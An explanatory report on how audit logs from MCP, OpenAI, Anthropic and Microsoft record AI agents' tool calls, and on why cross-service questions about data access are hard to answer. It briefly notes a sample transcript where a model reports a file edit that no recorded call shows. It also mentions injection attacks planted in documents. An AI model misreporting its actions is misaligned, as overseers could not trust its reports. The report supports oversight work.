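# Audit logs of AI agents' tool calls: what they record, and why questions across services are hard to answer

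## Tool calls and the records made of them

An audit log is a time-ordered record of who did what to which resource, kept so that someone can check it later. Banks and hospitals kept such logs long before AI agents existed, and designed them for human users. Someone signed in, opened a customer's file, changed a phone number and signed out, and every row carried that person's account name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this a short chain. A logged change leads back to a signed-in session, the session to a person, and one organisation can check the whole chain.

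An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, often over many steps. A chatbot produces text for a person to use, whereas an agent can plan and act in other software without a person taking each step. The cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes countries draw this distinction in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Many of the tools an agent calls, such as a chat service, a customer database and an email service, belong to different outside companies. Each company records what happened on its own machines, so usually none of them has a complete record of what the agent did.

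### How a tool call runs

A tool call is one request by an agent to a program or service. It consists of a tool name and some arguments (a search term, say, or a customer number), and a result follows. The model itself runs nothing. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company that makes the Claude models describes the arrangement as a contract: the model emits a structured request, other code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. In practice the steps are roughly these:

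1. A person types a request. The agent product sends it to the model along with a list of the available tools and the arguments each one accepts.
2. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments.
3. The product checks whether the call may go ahead. Some calls wait for the person to click "approve".
4. The product sends the call to the service, with a credential that proves it has permission.
5. The service acts (it looks something up, changes it or sends it) and returns a result or an error.
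6. The product adds the result to the conversation. The model then picks another tool, which starts the cycle again from step 2, or writes its final answer.

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools that servers offer. A server here is any program that offers tools, whether it runs on the user's own machine or across the internet. In the weather lookup that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives as an example, the request contains the tool name "get_weather" and the argument "New York", and the reply contains a line of text and a flag for whether the tool failed. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

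Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application the user interacts with, called the host, keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to read the rest of the conversation or see into other servers. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means a server normally cannot record what the user originally asked for.

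A connector lets an agent product call an outside service on a user's behalf. Anthropic offers connectors from Claude to services such as Slack (workplace messaging) and Google Drive. An organisation's owners can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked".

The credential in step 4 often determines whose name the service records. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a scheme for web connections in which the user approves access in a browser, and the client receives a token that it attaches to every request. The server may not pass this token on. To fetch data from another service, it therefore needs a second credential, and that service will record the account to which the second credential belongs. The scheme is optional, and a server that runs locally takes its credentials from its environment, for example from a stored key. Anthropic's ready-made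 connectors normally have each person sign in, so that Claude can access only what that person can. A custom connector can instead use one shared credential for many people's calls. It can then access whatever that credential allows, and the service cannot distinguish between those people.

### What a record can hold

Nine fields cover most of what anyone would want to know about a call.

| Field | Question it answers |
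|---|---|
| Time | When did the call happen, and what came before and after it? |
| User | For whom was the agent working? |
| Agent | Which agent or product made the call? |
| Model | Which model, in which version, chose it? |
| Tool | What kind of action was it? |
| Arguments | Which search words, which customer, which recipient? |
| Output | What came back to the agent? |
| Approval | Did a person allow this call, or did a standing rule? |
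| Outcome | Did the call succeed, fail or meet a refusal? |

Some details of a tool call are easy to confuse. Many logs have a single field for the actor (the person, agent or account recorded as having acted). If that field holds only "Alice", a reader cannot tell whether Alice opened a file or her agent did. A search's arguments contain the search words, but only its output shows which customers' details came back. An "approved" mark could mean that Alice read the call and agreed to it, or that an administrator chose "always allow" months earlier.

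An audit log differs from a debugging trace, though the two may contain much of the same material. A debugging trace is a developer's record of the steps inside a program, used to find faults and delays, and the developer can switch it off, keep only a sample or throw it away. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, similarly say that the software machine-learning teams use to track experiments serves developers' needs and often leaves out who approved a change and why. The word "logging" can refer to either kind of record. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the protocol's Logging feature, which carried diagnostic messages from servers to clients, as due for removal, and directs developers to ordinary error output or to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces. The same revision of the protocol still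 advises clients to log tool usage for audit purposes.

A chat transcript is the text of the conversation, including the request in the person's own words and the model's description of what it did. That description can be incomplete or wrong, so a reply such as "I've checked the account" is weaker evidence of a read than a row in the database's own log.

### One task at three grains

The grain of a log is what each row represents: a session, a prompt and its reply, a tool call, or a single request. To see why grain matters, suppose Alice works in sales at a company that leases coffee machines. She types: "Find out what Brandt Hotels has been complaining about, check their account, and send a short summary to our repair partner." Her agent searches Slack for the complaints, reads the hotel's entry in the sales database and emails a summary to the repair firm. The rows below show how logs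 of three different grains would record this task.

| Grain | Time | Contents of the row |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 10:02–10:05 | Alice; sales agent; three calls; tools: Slack, sales database, email |
| Prompt and reply | 10:02 | Alice's request in full; reply: "I've sent the repair partner a summary of three complaints about leaks." |
| Tool call | 10:02:40 | Slack search for "Brandt Hotels"; 14 messages |
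| Tool call | 10:03:11 | Sales database, read customer 1182; one entry |
| Tool call | 10:04:26 | Email to the repair firm's service desk; sent |

The session row shows that Alice's agent accessed the sales database and sent an email within the same few minutes, but it doesn't identify the customer or the recipient. If Alice had left one session open all day and given the agent forty tasks, the row would be even vaguer.

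The prompt-and-reply row is the only row in the table that records the reason for the task, but it doesn't record which entries the agent read. If the agent opened the entries of two other hotels with similar names before finding the right one, the reply might not mention them, and a reader of this row would count one customer when the agent had read the entries of three.

Tool-call rows would record all three reads and the recipient of the email. Unless each row carries an identifier for Alice's request, the rows show only that the calls happened close together, not that they were part of the same request. The email's row also does not show where the email's contents came from. To find out, someone has to compare the body of the email with customer 1182's entry, which is possible only if the log kept both. The 14 Slack messages may quote other customers' details, and a log that keeps the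 search words without the output cannot show whose.

A still more detailed log has one row for each request that reaches the service, so one decision by the model can leave two rows and be counted twice. Under MCP, a server may answer a call by asking for more input, and the client then sends the call again with a new request number. A client that loses its connection before the reply arrives must also send a new request with a new number. After a lost connection, the rows alone may not show whether the repair firm received one email or two.

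There is a good argument for recording each tool call in its own row, because individual calls can't be recovered from a row that summarizes a whole session. Session rows can still be built from the call rows if each one carries a session identifier. However, recording every call takes more storage and means keeping more of what customers and staff wrote.

### Two records of one call

Alice's agent and the sales database run on different systems, and each can write its own record of the same read. The agent product, or software around it, writes the agent-side record, and the service that the agent called writes the service-side record. The invented examples below show what the two might look like for the database read at 10:03.

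| | Agent-side record | Service-side record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:03:11 | 10:03:12 |
| Actor | Alice, through the sales agent | Alice's account, or "agent-connector" if everyone shares one key |
| Action | Tool "get_customer", argument 1182 | Read of entry 1182, 22 fields |
| Reason | Alice's request, if the log keeps prompts | Nothing |
| Approval | Standing rule: reads always allowed | Nothing; the credential was valid |
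| Origin | Alice's conversation | A network address of the agent's vendor |

The last line follows from how some connectors work. Anthropic's custom connectors contact the service from Anthropic's cloud rather than the user's device, so the address in the service's log would not lead to Alice's laptop.

The agent's log and the service's log each record events that the other misses. If the agent reads a file on Alice's own disk, there may be no outside service to record it. If a script on another machine uses Alice's key, the database will record the read but the agent's log won't. Surapani and colleagues use "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can tie to a task a person authorised. They regard such calls as more dangerous than calls without credentials, because they pass every formal check. They also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance,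 an industry body, and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They qualify what they draw from that figure with "if representative", and the caution seems right.

Joining the two records is easy in Alice's case because the customer number matches and the clocks are a second apart. With several hundred agents working under one key, it becomes guesswork. A correlation identifier, a value passed through every step of a task, would let records from different systems be matched without guessing if every system recorded it. Sessions are little help because the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed them from the protocol. To relate one call to the next, a server has to issue its own identifier and rely on the model to send it back.

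### A question to test a log with

Suppose that Alice's company hears a rumour about leaked customer data, and a manager asks:

*Which customer records did agents acting for Alice read last Tuesday, and did any of that data leave the company?*

Anyone who had watched Alice's screen could answer this question. Answering it from logs is harder than it seems, and with real products the answer is usually incomplete.

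- "Agents acting for Alice" may be several agents from several vendors. Each log has to name Alice, including the logs of services that know only a shared key.
- "Customer records" certainly covers entry 1182. It probably also covers Slack messages that quote a customer's details, and only the output of the search would reveal those.
- "Last Tuesday" requires that the logs agree on a time zone and that nobody has deleted them yet.
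- "Leave the company" needs both the recipient and the contents of the email. The company also has to decide what counts as outside. The customer's entry went into a conversation that the model processes, perhaps on its maker's servers, and connected services handle data on their own infrastructure under their own terms.

Even a full answer comes too late to help the customer, since a row that follows an email cannot call the email back.

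### What recent guidance asks for

Most official advice is general. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence and cyber-security agency, recommends "logging of actions and outcomes" alongside live monitoring and a way to halt an agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification advises clients to log tool usage but doesn't specify which fields to record, and the same page doesn't list logging among servers' duties. A service's own record of an MCP call therefore depends on what the service's owner chose to build.

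TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade-press checklist for heads of security, covers most of the nine fields above and adds the model's reasoning. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They want agent developers to record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. They also want users to be able to see what the agent did on their behalf. Where several agents work together, Bengio and colleagues would make whoever runs the coordinating layer responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent across organisations.

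Ojewale and colleagues describe the format most concretely, though they focus mainly on the life of a model, from training data through fine-tuning to deployment, and single tool calls are a small part of it. They define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people who approved them. Every event has the same few core fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, and an optional signature. It also has two hashes, or short fingerprints of data, that chain each entry to the one before. The tool and its arguments would have to go into the details.

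Ojewale and colleagues treat an approval as an event in its own right, with an owner, a rationale and a scope, and say changes to an agent's tools should be traceable to a person and a time. Such a trail could show Alice's company who gave the sales agent the ability to send email, which a plain call log would not. It would help less with the content of calls. To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs under stricter access. Someone who already holds a text can use a hash to check that it matches the logged one, but nobody can read a list of customers from a hash.

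Besides inputs, outputs, policy decisions and the chain of authority behind a call, Surapani and colleagues ask for provenance links, which record which earlier outputs fed into which later actions. These links are the most useful item on their list for the second half of the manager's question, because a reader could use them to trace how customer 1182's entry reached the email without comparing texts by hand. Surapani and colleagues also note that the links take the most resources to record and search at scale, and that a log complete enough to answer everything is a valuable target for attackers.

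European law requires less than this. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. As Surapani and colleagues point out, the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability but leaves the design open, and many agents fall outside the high-risk class, probably including a sales assistant like Alice's. In the United States, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put questions to the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that was open for comment until April 2026. Two of the questions were how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie an agent's action back to the human who authorised it.

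## Logs kept by the company that makes the agent: OpenAI and Anthropic

The maker of an agent product is well placed to keep the agent-side record, because its product sends each call and usually returns the result to the model on the maker's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer such a record to large customers. OpenAI writes one row per event, while Anthropic rebuilds each agent session as a transcript.

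### OpenAI's event files

In July 2024, OpenAI gave customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, a first compliance interface for looking up conversations, uploaded files and the list of users. According to a December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), that interface has become part of a larger system, the Compliance Logs Platform. The platform produces log files that each cover a window of time, appear within minutes of the events and cannot be edited later.

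OpenAI still offers lookups of the current state alongside the event files. If Alice links Slack to ChatGPT on Monday and removes the link on Wednesday, a lookup on Friday would presumably find no link, but the event files would have a row for each change.

Elastic, which makes software for storing and searching logs, has built an integration that copies these files into its own product. The integration's documentation covers eight types of event.

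| Event type | What one row stands for |
|---|---|
| AUTH_LOG | A sign-in, a logout or the issue of a token, with network address and location |
| APP_AUTH_LOG | A user linking or unlinking a connector |
| APP_LOG | A request to a connector, or the connector's response |
| CODEX_LOG | A step by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a prompt, a reply, a tool call), or a change to its plugins, environments or access tokens |
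| CODEX_SECURITY_LOG | A finding from a Codex security scan, or a change to a scan's settings |
| AUDIT_LOG | An administrative change, such as a new role, an invitation or a workspace policy |
| CUSTOM_AGENTS_LOG | An event involving an agent built in the workspace, such as a run, a memory access or a connector call |
| CONVERSATION_MESSAGE | One message from a user or from the assistant |

Tool calls appear under APP_LOG, CODEX_LOG and CUSTOM_AGENTS_LOG, so someone who searched only the connector rows for everything agents did for Alice could miss some. Message rows also contain some evidence of tool use. In a sample from Sumo Logic, another log-analysis company, an assistant's message lists the tools the assistant used, including the browser, which is enough to find the conversations worth opening.

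In its quickstart guide, OpenAI (2025) provides scripts that download whole files of one event type from after a given time. The scripts can't filter by user or tool, so to find Alice's Slack searches with them, her company would download everybody's connector calls and search its own copy. The available logs also depend on the account's scope. According to Cribl, which makes software for routing log data, an account set up for a whole organisation gets only APP_LOG and APP_AUTH_LOG, and the other types are available only workspace by workspace.

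### One Slack search, field by field

Elastic's documentation includes a sample APP_LOG row for a Slack search that ChatGPT made through MCP. The fictional user in that row is also named Alice (Alice Martin).

| Field | Value in the sample | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | A unique string | Identifies this row |
| principal | A workspace identifier | The customer's ChatGPT workspace |
| actor | Account user; an ID and an email address | The person using ChatGPT |
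| timestamp | 15 July 2026, 15:39:18 UTC, to the microsecond | When the event happened |
| app_id, app_name | An ID; "Slack" | The connector |
| app_type | "MCP" | How ChatGPT reached the connector |
| conversation_id | A short code | The chat in which the search took place |
| log_type | "request" | The call going out, as opposed to the result |
| input | Search words "in:general after:2026-07-14"; at most 20 results; newest first; bots included | The arguments |
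| _meta (inside input) | App version, language, a location in London, three opaque identifiers | Details of the user's device and session |

Of the nine fields that cover most questions about a call, the row has the time, the user and the arguments in full. The row's type identifies the agent, because OpenAI creates an APP_LOG row only when ChatGPT calls a connector. The row therefore can't be mistaken for a Slack search that Alice Martin ran herself. The sample has no model name and no information about approval. The output and the outcome are in the response, which OpenAI logs as a separate event.

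The row shows that the connector was Slack but doesn't name the tool, although ChatGPT must have sent the name because MCP requires it. The arguments here make it obvious that the tool was some kind of search. Calls that change something can be harder to identify, since a channel and a piece of text could be the arguments for posting a message immediately, scheduling one or saving a draft.

The row also has no identifier that pairs a request with its response. Pairing them is simple when calls run one after another, but suppose Alice's agent at the coffee-machine company sends three Slack searches at once, for "Brandt Hotels", "Brandt leak" and "Brandt invoice". The log gains six rows, a request and a response for each search, all with the same person, connector and conversation. Elastic describes the query field as part of request rows, and a separate output field holds what the connector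 returned, so an investigator has to match requests to responses by their order and contents. A result full of messages about leaks is easy to match, but an empty one is not, and which search came back empty can matter in an inquiry.

The evidence that APP_LOG has no tool name or call identifier is good but not conclusive. Elastic's list of APP_LOG fields includes neither, but the list alone is weak evidence because it omits fields that Elastic moves into its common schema, such as the user's email address. The original row preserved in the sample also has neither field. However, Elastic filled that row with mock values for an early release of the integration, version 0.1.0, so live rows from OpenAI may contain more.

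The Codex log is more detailed. Its rows can include a session_id, turn_id and call_id, the tool's input and result, a status, and a decision field that shows whether someone approved or denied a suggested call. A reader can group everything Codex did in response to one prompt without guessing. But if the actor is an API key, Elastic's list has only a redacted identifier for the key, and the company has to find out who was using it.

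### Thirty days, and who may open the files

OpenAI keeps the rows for 30 days. A customer that wants them for longer has to download them continuously and store them itself, often in a SIEM, a system that gathers logs from many sources. If the rumour about leaked data reaches Alice's company five weeks after the Tuesday in question, the connector rows will be gone from the platform, and the company will have a copy only if it had already set up the download.

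A program reads the files with an Admin key that works for a single workspace. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only a workspace owner can grant broad compliance access or access to conversation messages. An owner or an admin can grant access to individual categories, such as the audit, authentication or app logs.

This split keeps the text of conversations in fewer hands, but app-log rows can still contain the search words and whatever the connector returned. An admin who can't give a security tool access to Alice's conversations could still give it access to the Slack messages her agent read, including customers' complaints. OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* warns that individual logs can contain sensitive information. It also notes that an owner's new key can default to all permissions and no expiry date, so a careless owner could create such a key without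 meaning to.

### Anthropic's transcripts

Anthropic's Compliance API includes an Activity Feed with one row per event, such as a sign-in, a file upload or the creation of a chat. The feed keeps its rows for six years but leaves out prompts and responses, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. Other endpoints (addresses that a program can query) return the contents of chats and files, and a further set returns transcripts from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and Claude Code, its coding agent.

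Here the records are organised by session. A list endpoint returns a short entry for each session, with the user, the product, the organisation and the times of the earliest and latest activity. A second endpoint returns the session's prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results in order. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains how the company assembles these transcripts for agents that run on a user's own computer. The program on the computer has to send each prompt and tool result to the model, and the model's replies come back the same way. Anthropic records this traffic on its servers and reconstructs the conversation from it, without installing anything on the computer.

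In the sample transcript on that page, a user asks for a fix to a failing test. The reply contains a short sentence and a tool-use block with an identifier, the tool name "Read" and the path of the test file. The next message holds the result under the same identifier, with an error flag and the first lines of the file. In the last message, the model attributes the failure to a stale expiry time and reports that it has updated the test.

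Unlike OpenAI's connector sample, this record has a block that names the tool and a shared identifier that ties each result to its call, however many calls run at once. In Cowork and Claude Code, a connector call's name includes both the server and the tool, so searching the tool names for "slack" will find Slack calls if the server's name contains the word.

That last message describes a change to the file, but the only tool call in the transcript is a read. Anthropic probably shortened the example. In a real transcript, a reader would have to ask whether the edit was made but not recorded, or never made.

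A transcript doesn't show exactly when a tool call ran, because every message that Anthropic reconstructs from one request to the model gets that request's time. In the sample, the prompt and the tool call both have 14:02:11, and the result has 14:02:38. The agent read the file sometime in those 27 seconds, which might include a wait for the user to click "approve". Someone matching such a call to one row in a busy database's log would have to search the whole interval.

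The transcripts leave out several things:

- The model's thinking and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the product gives the model).
- The definitions of the tools. If a misleading description led the model to pick a tool, the transcript won't show it.
- Images, PDFs and other content that isn't text, although a placeholder marks most of them in local sessions.
- Anything past the first 10,000 bytes of a tool's input or of a text entry in its result, unless the program that fetches the transcript asks for more. The ceiling is about one megabyte per entry.

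The 10,000-byte default is the most likely of these to cause mistakes. A long list of customers could be cut off partway, and a reader who missed the "truncated" flag would count too few. Anthropic does not mask anything it returns, so a password in a tool result appears unchanged.

Anthropic cannot verify who wrote some messages. The program on the user's computer sends the earlier conversation with each new request, and that history could contain a reply the model never gave. If a message matches none of the replies Anthropic captured, Anthropic labels it "client-asserted", meaning that nobody has verified the author. This is a useful safeguard because readers of the transcript could otherwise mistake a fabricated reply for a real one.

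Any code that an agent writes and runs creates a bigger gap. Claude Science, a desktop app that the same endpoints cover, calls its connectors from inside code. No block in its transcripts has a connector's name, and the connector's output appears only if the code printed it. If the code read 500 customer records and printed one average, the transcript would have only the code and that number. A reader could tell from the code that it read customer records, but might not be able to tell which ones.

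### How Cowork came into the record

For the first months of 2026, Anthropic's customers had no such record of Cowork. At the end of March, Anthropic's help page said that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. Cowork stored conversation history on users' own computers. Anthropic advised organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. A company could therefore retrieve what Alice typed into an ordinary chat with Claude, but not the sessions of an agent that opened her files and acted on them.

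Anthropic promoted Cowork to companies while the gap was open. Its spring 2026 announcement, *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, made Cowork generally available on all paid plans and added controls for administrators. The warning was still in the documentation in mid-May. By then, lawyers had become Cowork's largest group of users, as eva's *Anthropic's own docs say don't use Cowork for regulated workloads* (2026), an item in a legal technology digest, pointed out. Law firms may have to show later what happened to a client's file.

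Anthropic closed most of the gap in mid-2026. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced transcripts for Cowork on desktop, web and mobile, and for Claude Code on the command line and in the desktop app. Coverage began as a beta for Enterprise customers. It is now stable for Cowork, Claude Code and the Microsoft 365 add-ins, and still in beta for Claude Science, the Google add-ins and the Chrome extension.

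Some work remains outside:

- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, including scheduled ones.
- Claude Code sessions that use a developer's API key instead of an Enterprise sign-in, or that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.
- Local sessions under zero data retention, an arrangement for customers who don't want Anthropic to keep their content.
- In organisations set up for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, local sessions from any product other than Cowork and Claude Code. Anthropic stores the Cowork and Claude Code sessions for 30 days, whereas the default for local sessions elsewhere is six years.

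The exclusions for Claude Code have been in place since the launch and remained after the beta ended. Because of them, a developer can run the same program on one laptop with two different sign-ins and leave a transcript for only one of them, so a missing transcript doesn't prove that nothing happened.

Agents that customers build on Anthropic's developer platform are also missing from the logs. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* states that the API logs administrative events and file activity on that platform, but not interactions with the model. If Alice's company had built her sales agent with a Claude model, the company would have to keep its own record of the agent's tool calls.

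Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* explains that only the organisation's Primary Owner can switch on the Compliance API. Activity events and transcripts of sessions on members' machines exist only for periods when it was on, so a company that enables it after hearing the rumour will have neither for last Tuesday.

Searching by person can miss sessions. For Cowork sessions in the cloud, a program can request the sessions of up to ten named users, and the filter checks who owns each session. A scheduled task that runs in the cloud belongs to an agent, with the person who started it in a separate field. Anthropic notes that the filter excludes all such sessions. A search for Alice's sessions would miss every cloud task she had scheduled, although the manager's question about "agents acting for Alice" covers them. Sessions on users' machines can't be filtered by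 user, so anyone looking for Alice's has to list everyone's and pick out hers.

### The separate OpenTelemetry stream

Anthropic's customers can also collect an event log of Cowork through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces. An administrator enters the address of a collector, a server that the customer runs, and Cowork sends events to it as they happen. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* lists the Team and Enterprise plans as eligible. The event log is important for Team customers because the Compliance API is for Enterprise and developer-platform customers.

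Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents five kinds of event: a user's prompt, a tool's result, a decision about permission, a request to the model and a failed request. All events that follow from one prompt have the same prompt.id. A reader could use it to collect the Slack search, the database read and the email that came from Alice's single request, without everything else she did that morning. The prompt.id works as a correlation identifier inside Cowork, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that Slack or the database receives it.

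The stream also records approvals, which the transcript blocks don't, and gives a source for each decision. The value "config" means the decision came from a setting, and "hook" means it came from a program that the customer runs at that point in the agent's loop. Other values mean the user chose, with separate values for permanent and temporary permission. The stream therefore shows whether Alice clicked "approve" on this email or a rule that someone set months ago allowed it.

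The stream provides much less information about content. By default, current versions of Cowork send only metadata, without prompt text or tool arguments. An administrator can turn these on for sessions started in the desktop app, but not for those started on the web or on a phone. Even then, a Cowork event gives the size of a tool's result in bytes, not the result itself. Someone reading the stream could learn that a read of the sales database returned 4 kilobytes, but would need the transcript to see whose entry it was.

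A customer can match the two records by user. Every OpenTelemetry event has a field called user.account_id, in the same format as the user identifiers in Anthropic's administrative interfaces. In the Compliance API, user.id is the person's account, but in the OpenTelemetry stream it is an anonymous identifier for a device or installation, so a join on the two user.id fields would find nothing.

When Anthropic introduced the shared account identifier in spring 2026, the Compliance API held no Cowork sessions, so a customer could link Alice's Cowork events only to her sign-ins and chats. Now the customer can also link them to her Cowork transcripts. But Anthropic describes only the organisation and user identifiers as shared. These link an event to the right person, and the customer still has to use the tool's name and the time to find the right call in that person's transcripts.

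### What each grain answers cheaply

An event log suits questions about many people. Suppose the coffee-machine company has 400 staff who each run five agent sessions a day, and someone wants to know who used the Slack connector on Tuesday. With OpenAI's files, a program can filter Tuesday's APP_LOG rows for the app name "Slack" and list the actors without opening any conversations. With Anthropic's transcripts, a program has to list the day's 2,000 sessions, which takes four requests at the maximum of 500 sessions each, then fetch at least 2,000 transcripts and search them all for Slack calls. The company could skip this if it also collected the OpenTelemetry stream and had turned on the tool details that include the server's name.

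A transcript is better for questions about one task. It has, in order, the request in Alice's words, the calls it led to, what came back and what the agent did next. To see whether customer 1182's details went into the email, a reader opens the session and compares the database result with the text of the email a few messages later. In OpenAI's files the same material is spread over message rows and connector rows. The conversation identifier on each connector row should lead to the right chat, but someone has to combine the rows and match each result to its request.

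| Question | OpenAI's event rows | Anthropic's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the Slack connector on Tuesday? | Filter one type of row | Fetch and search every session, or use the OpenTelemetry stream |
| Which result came from which search? | Codex: by identifier. Connectors: by order, time and content | By identifier |
| Why did the agent make the call? | Join with the conversation's message rows | In the same transcript |
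| Did a person approve the call? | Codex: a decision field. Connectors: nothing in the sample | In the OpenTelemetry stream |
| Did data from one tool go into another? | Compare rows after joining them | Compare messages in one session |

Transcripts and event rows differ mostly in the work and storage they require. A program can cut a transcript into one row per tool call, and it can sort event rows into something like a transcript. Transcripts are probably the safer starting point because they already attach each result to its call and include the reason for the task. But a company that keeps them has to store and protect far more of what its staff wrote, including parts unrelated to any tool.

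If Alice uses both companies' products, neither level of detail is enough on its own to answer the manager's question, because her company would have two records of her Tuesday in two formats. The samples from both companies include her email address, which Anthropic's session list gives along with the account identifier.

### Where both records stop

OpenAI and Anthropic record tool calls from the agent's end, so their logs can show what the agent sent to a service and what the service sent back, but not what the service did in between or afterwards. Anthropic states this limit for work on a user's own computer, where a transcript does not show "what occurred on the device". The same limit applies to remote services.

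When the agent emails the repair firm, the tool's result is "sent", and both companies' logs would store that word. If the address belongs to a mailing list with forty members, some of them at other firms, the mail system delivers forty copies, but the agent's log still has one call and one recipient. The manager, who asked about data leaving the company, needs to know about those other firms.

Reads have the same problem. Suppose Alice's company puts its own MCP server between the agent and the sales database, with a tool that summarises a customer's account. The agent calls it once for Brandt Hotels and gets back three sentences. To write them, the server may have read entry 1182, the parent company's entry and two years of invoices. The agent-side record shows one call and the three sentences. Only the database, or a log on the server, could show how many customers' entries the server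 read.

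## Microsoft's audit log for Copilot

Microsoft makes an agent, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but it also runs many of the services that the agent reads. Its AI assistant, Copilot, works inside Word, Outlook and Teams and in its own chat window, and it answers from files, emails and messages that a company keeps with Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore record both the agent's side and the service's side of a read in one place.

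Microsoft Purview is a set of tools for searching, keeping and protecting an organisation's data. Its audit log covers what users and administrators do across Microsoft's services. If a company has auditing switched on, Microsoft automatically adds records of Copilot use, under the type CopilotInteraction. A record typically covers one prompt and its reply, and can cover several messages if Copilot sends more than one in reply. It contains identifiers for the messages and a list of the files, emails and other items Copilot reached, but none of their text.

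### A sample record

Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a sample in which someone uses Copilot's chat, and Copilot reads a Word document and searches the web.

| Field | Value in the sample | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| CreationTime | 14 December 2023, 02:11:55 | When the interaction happened |
| UserId | An administrator's account in a test organisation | The person using Copilot |
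| ClientIP, ClientRegion | A network address; "IN" | Where the person was |
| AppHost | "Bing" | Where the chat ran (here the Edge browser or a similar page) |
| Messages | Two identifiers, one of them marked as the prompt | Which messages the record covers |
| AccessedResources | "Document1.docx"; action "Read"; its address in SharePoint; the identifier of a sensitivity label | What Copilot reached (SharePoint is Microsoft's file store for teams) |
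| AISystemPlugin | "BingWebSearch" | Copilot used the public web |
| ModelTransparencyDetails | "DEEP_LEO" | The model's name, with no version |
| ThreadId | A long code | The conversation |

This row shows who used Copilot and when, which document it read, where that document is, and whether someone had labelled it as sensitive. It does not show the user's prompt, Copilot's answer, or the search terms sent to Bing. Copilot decides whether a web search would improve the answer, so Alice could name a customer in a prompt without meaning to search the web. The record would then show that a search took place, but the manager who wants to know whether data left the company would have to look elsewhere for the search terms.

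Microsoft seems to have assembled the sample from several events. The user belongs to a test organisation, but the document is on Microsoft's own SharePoint site. The message identifiers look like millisecond timestamps from May 2024, five months after the record's date. The sample is a reliable guide to the format but weaker evidence of how Copilot behaves.

In Microsoft's other sample, the user has a document called AboutElephants.docx open in Word and asks Copilot something. The list of accessed resources is empty, and the document appears in a separate field, Contexts, which describes where the user was at the time. Copilot may well have read the document to answer, but the record doesn't show whether it did. Anyone listing the files that Copilot read for Alice should therefore collect both fields and treat the Contexts entries as probable reads.

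Microsoft has since documented more fields than the samples contain. A record can now give the name, identifier and version of a custom agent. For each resource, it can show whether the access succeeded, whether a policy blocked it, and whether Microsoft detected an injection attack (text planted in a document to steer the model). Prompts have a similar flag for attempts to get the model to break its rules. There is also a field for the size of each message, but Microsoft doesn't use it, so a reader can't tell how long a reply was.

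Even with these additions, the list of resources identifies only files, not which parts of them Copilot read. Suppose Alice's company keeps its complaints in one spreadsheet with 300 customers on it. If Copilot used the spreadsheet to answer a question about one customer, Brandt Hotels, the record would list the spreadsheet but not show whether Copilot read the details of one customer or all 300. The items in the list also have no individual timestamps, so when Copilot reads six files for one answer, the record doesn't show which it opened first or which one led it to the next.

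The list may also be longer than a user would expect, because Copilot can consult files briefly while looking for an answer. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), an article from the independent administrators' guide Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot opened certain files for someone, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files.

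### Where the text is kept

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, keeps a copy of each prompt and reply in the user's mailbox, in a folder that Outlook doesn't display. Compliance staff search it with eDiscovery, Purview's tool for gathering evidence in legal cases. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's security blog, gives the steps. To read Alice's prompts and Copilot's replies from Tuesday, an investigator would add her mailbox to a search, filter for "Copilot activity" and set the date.

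Keyword searches are riskier because eDiscovery returns only matching messages. A search for "Brandt" would find Alice's prompt but miss a reply that summarised three complaints without repeating the hotel's name. A premium option adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after each match. Another collects the files that a reply refers to, which helps show what information Copilot had but can make the export much larger.

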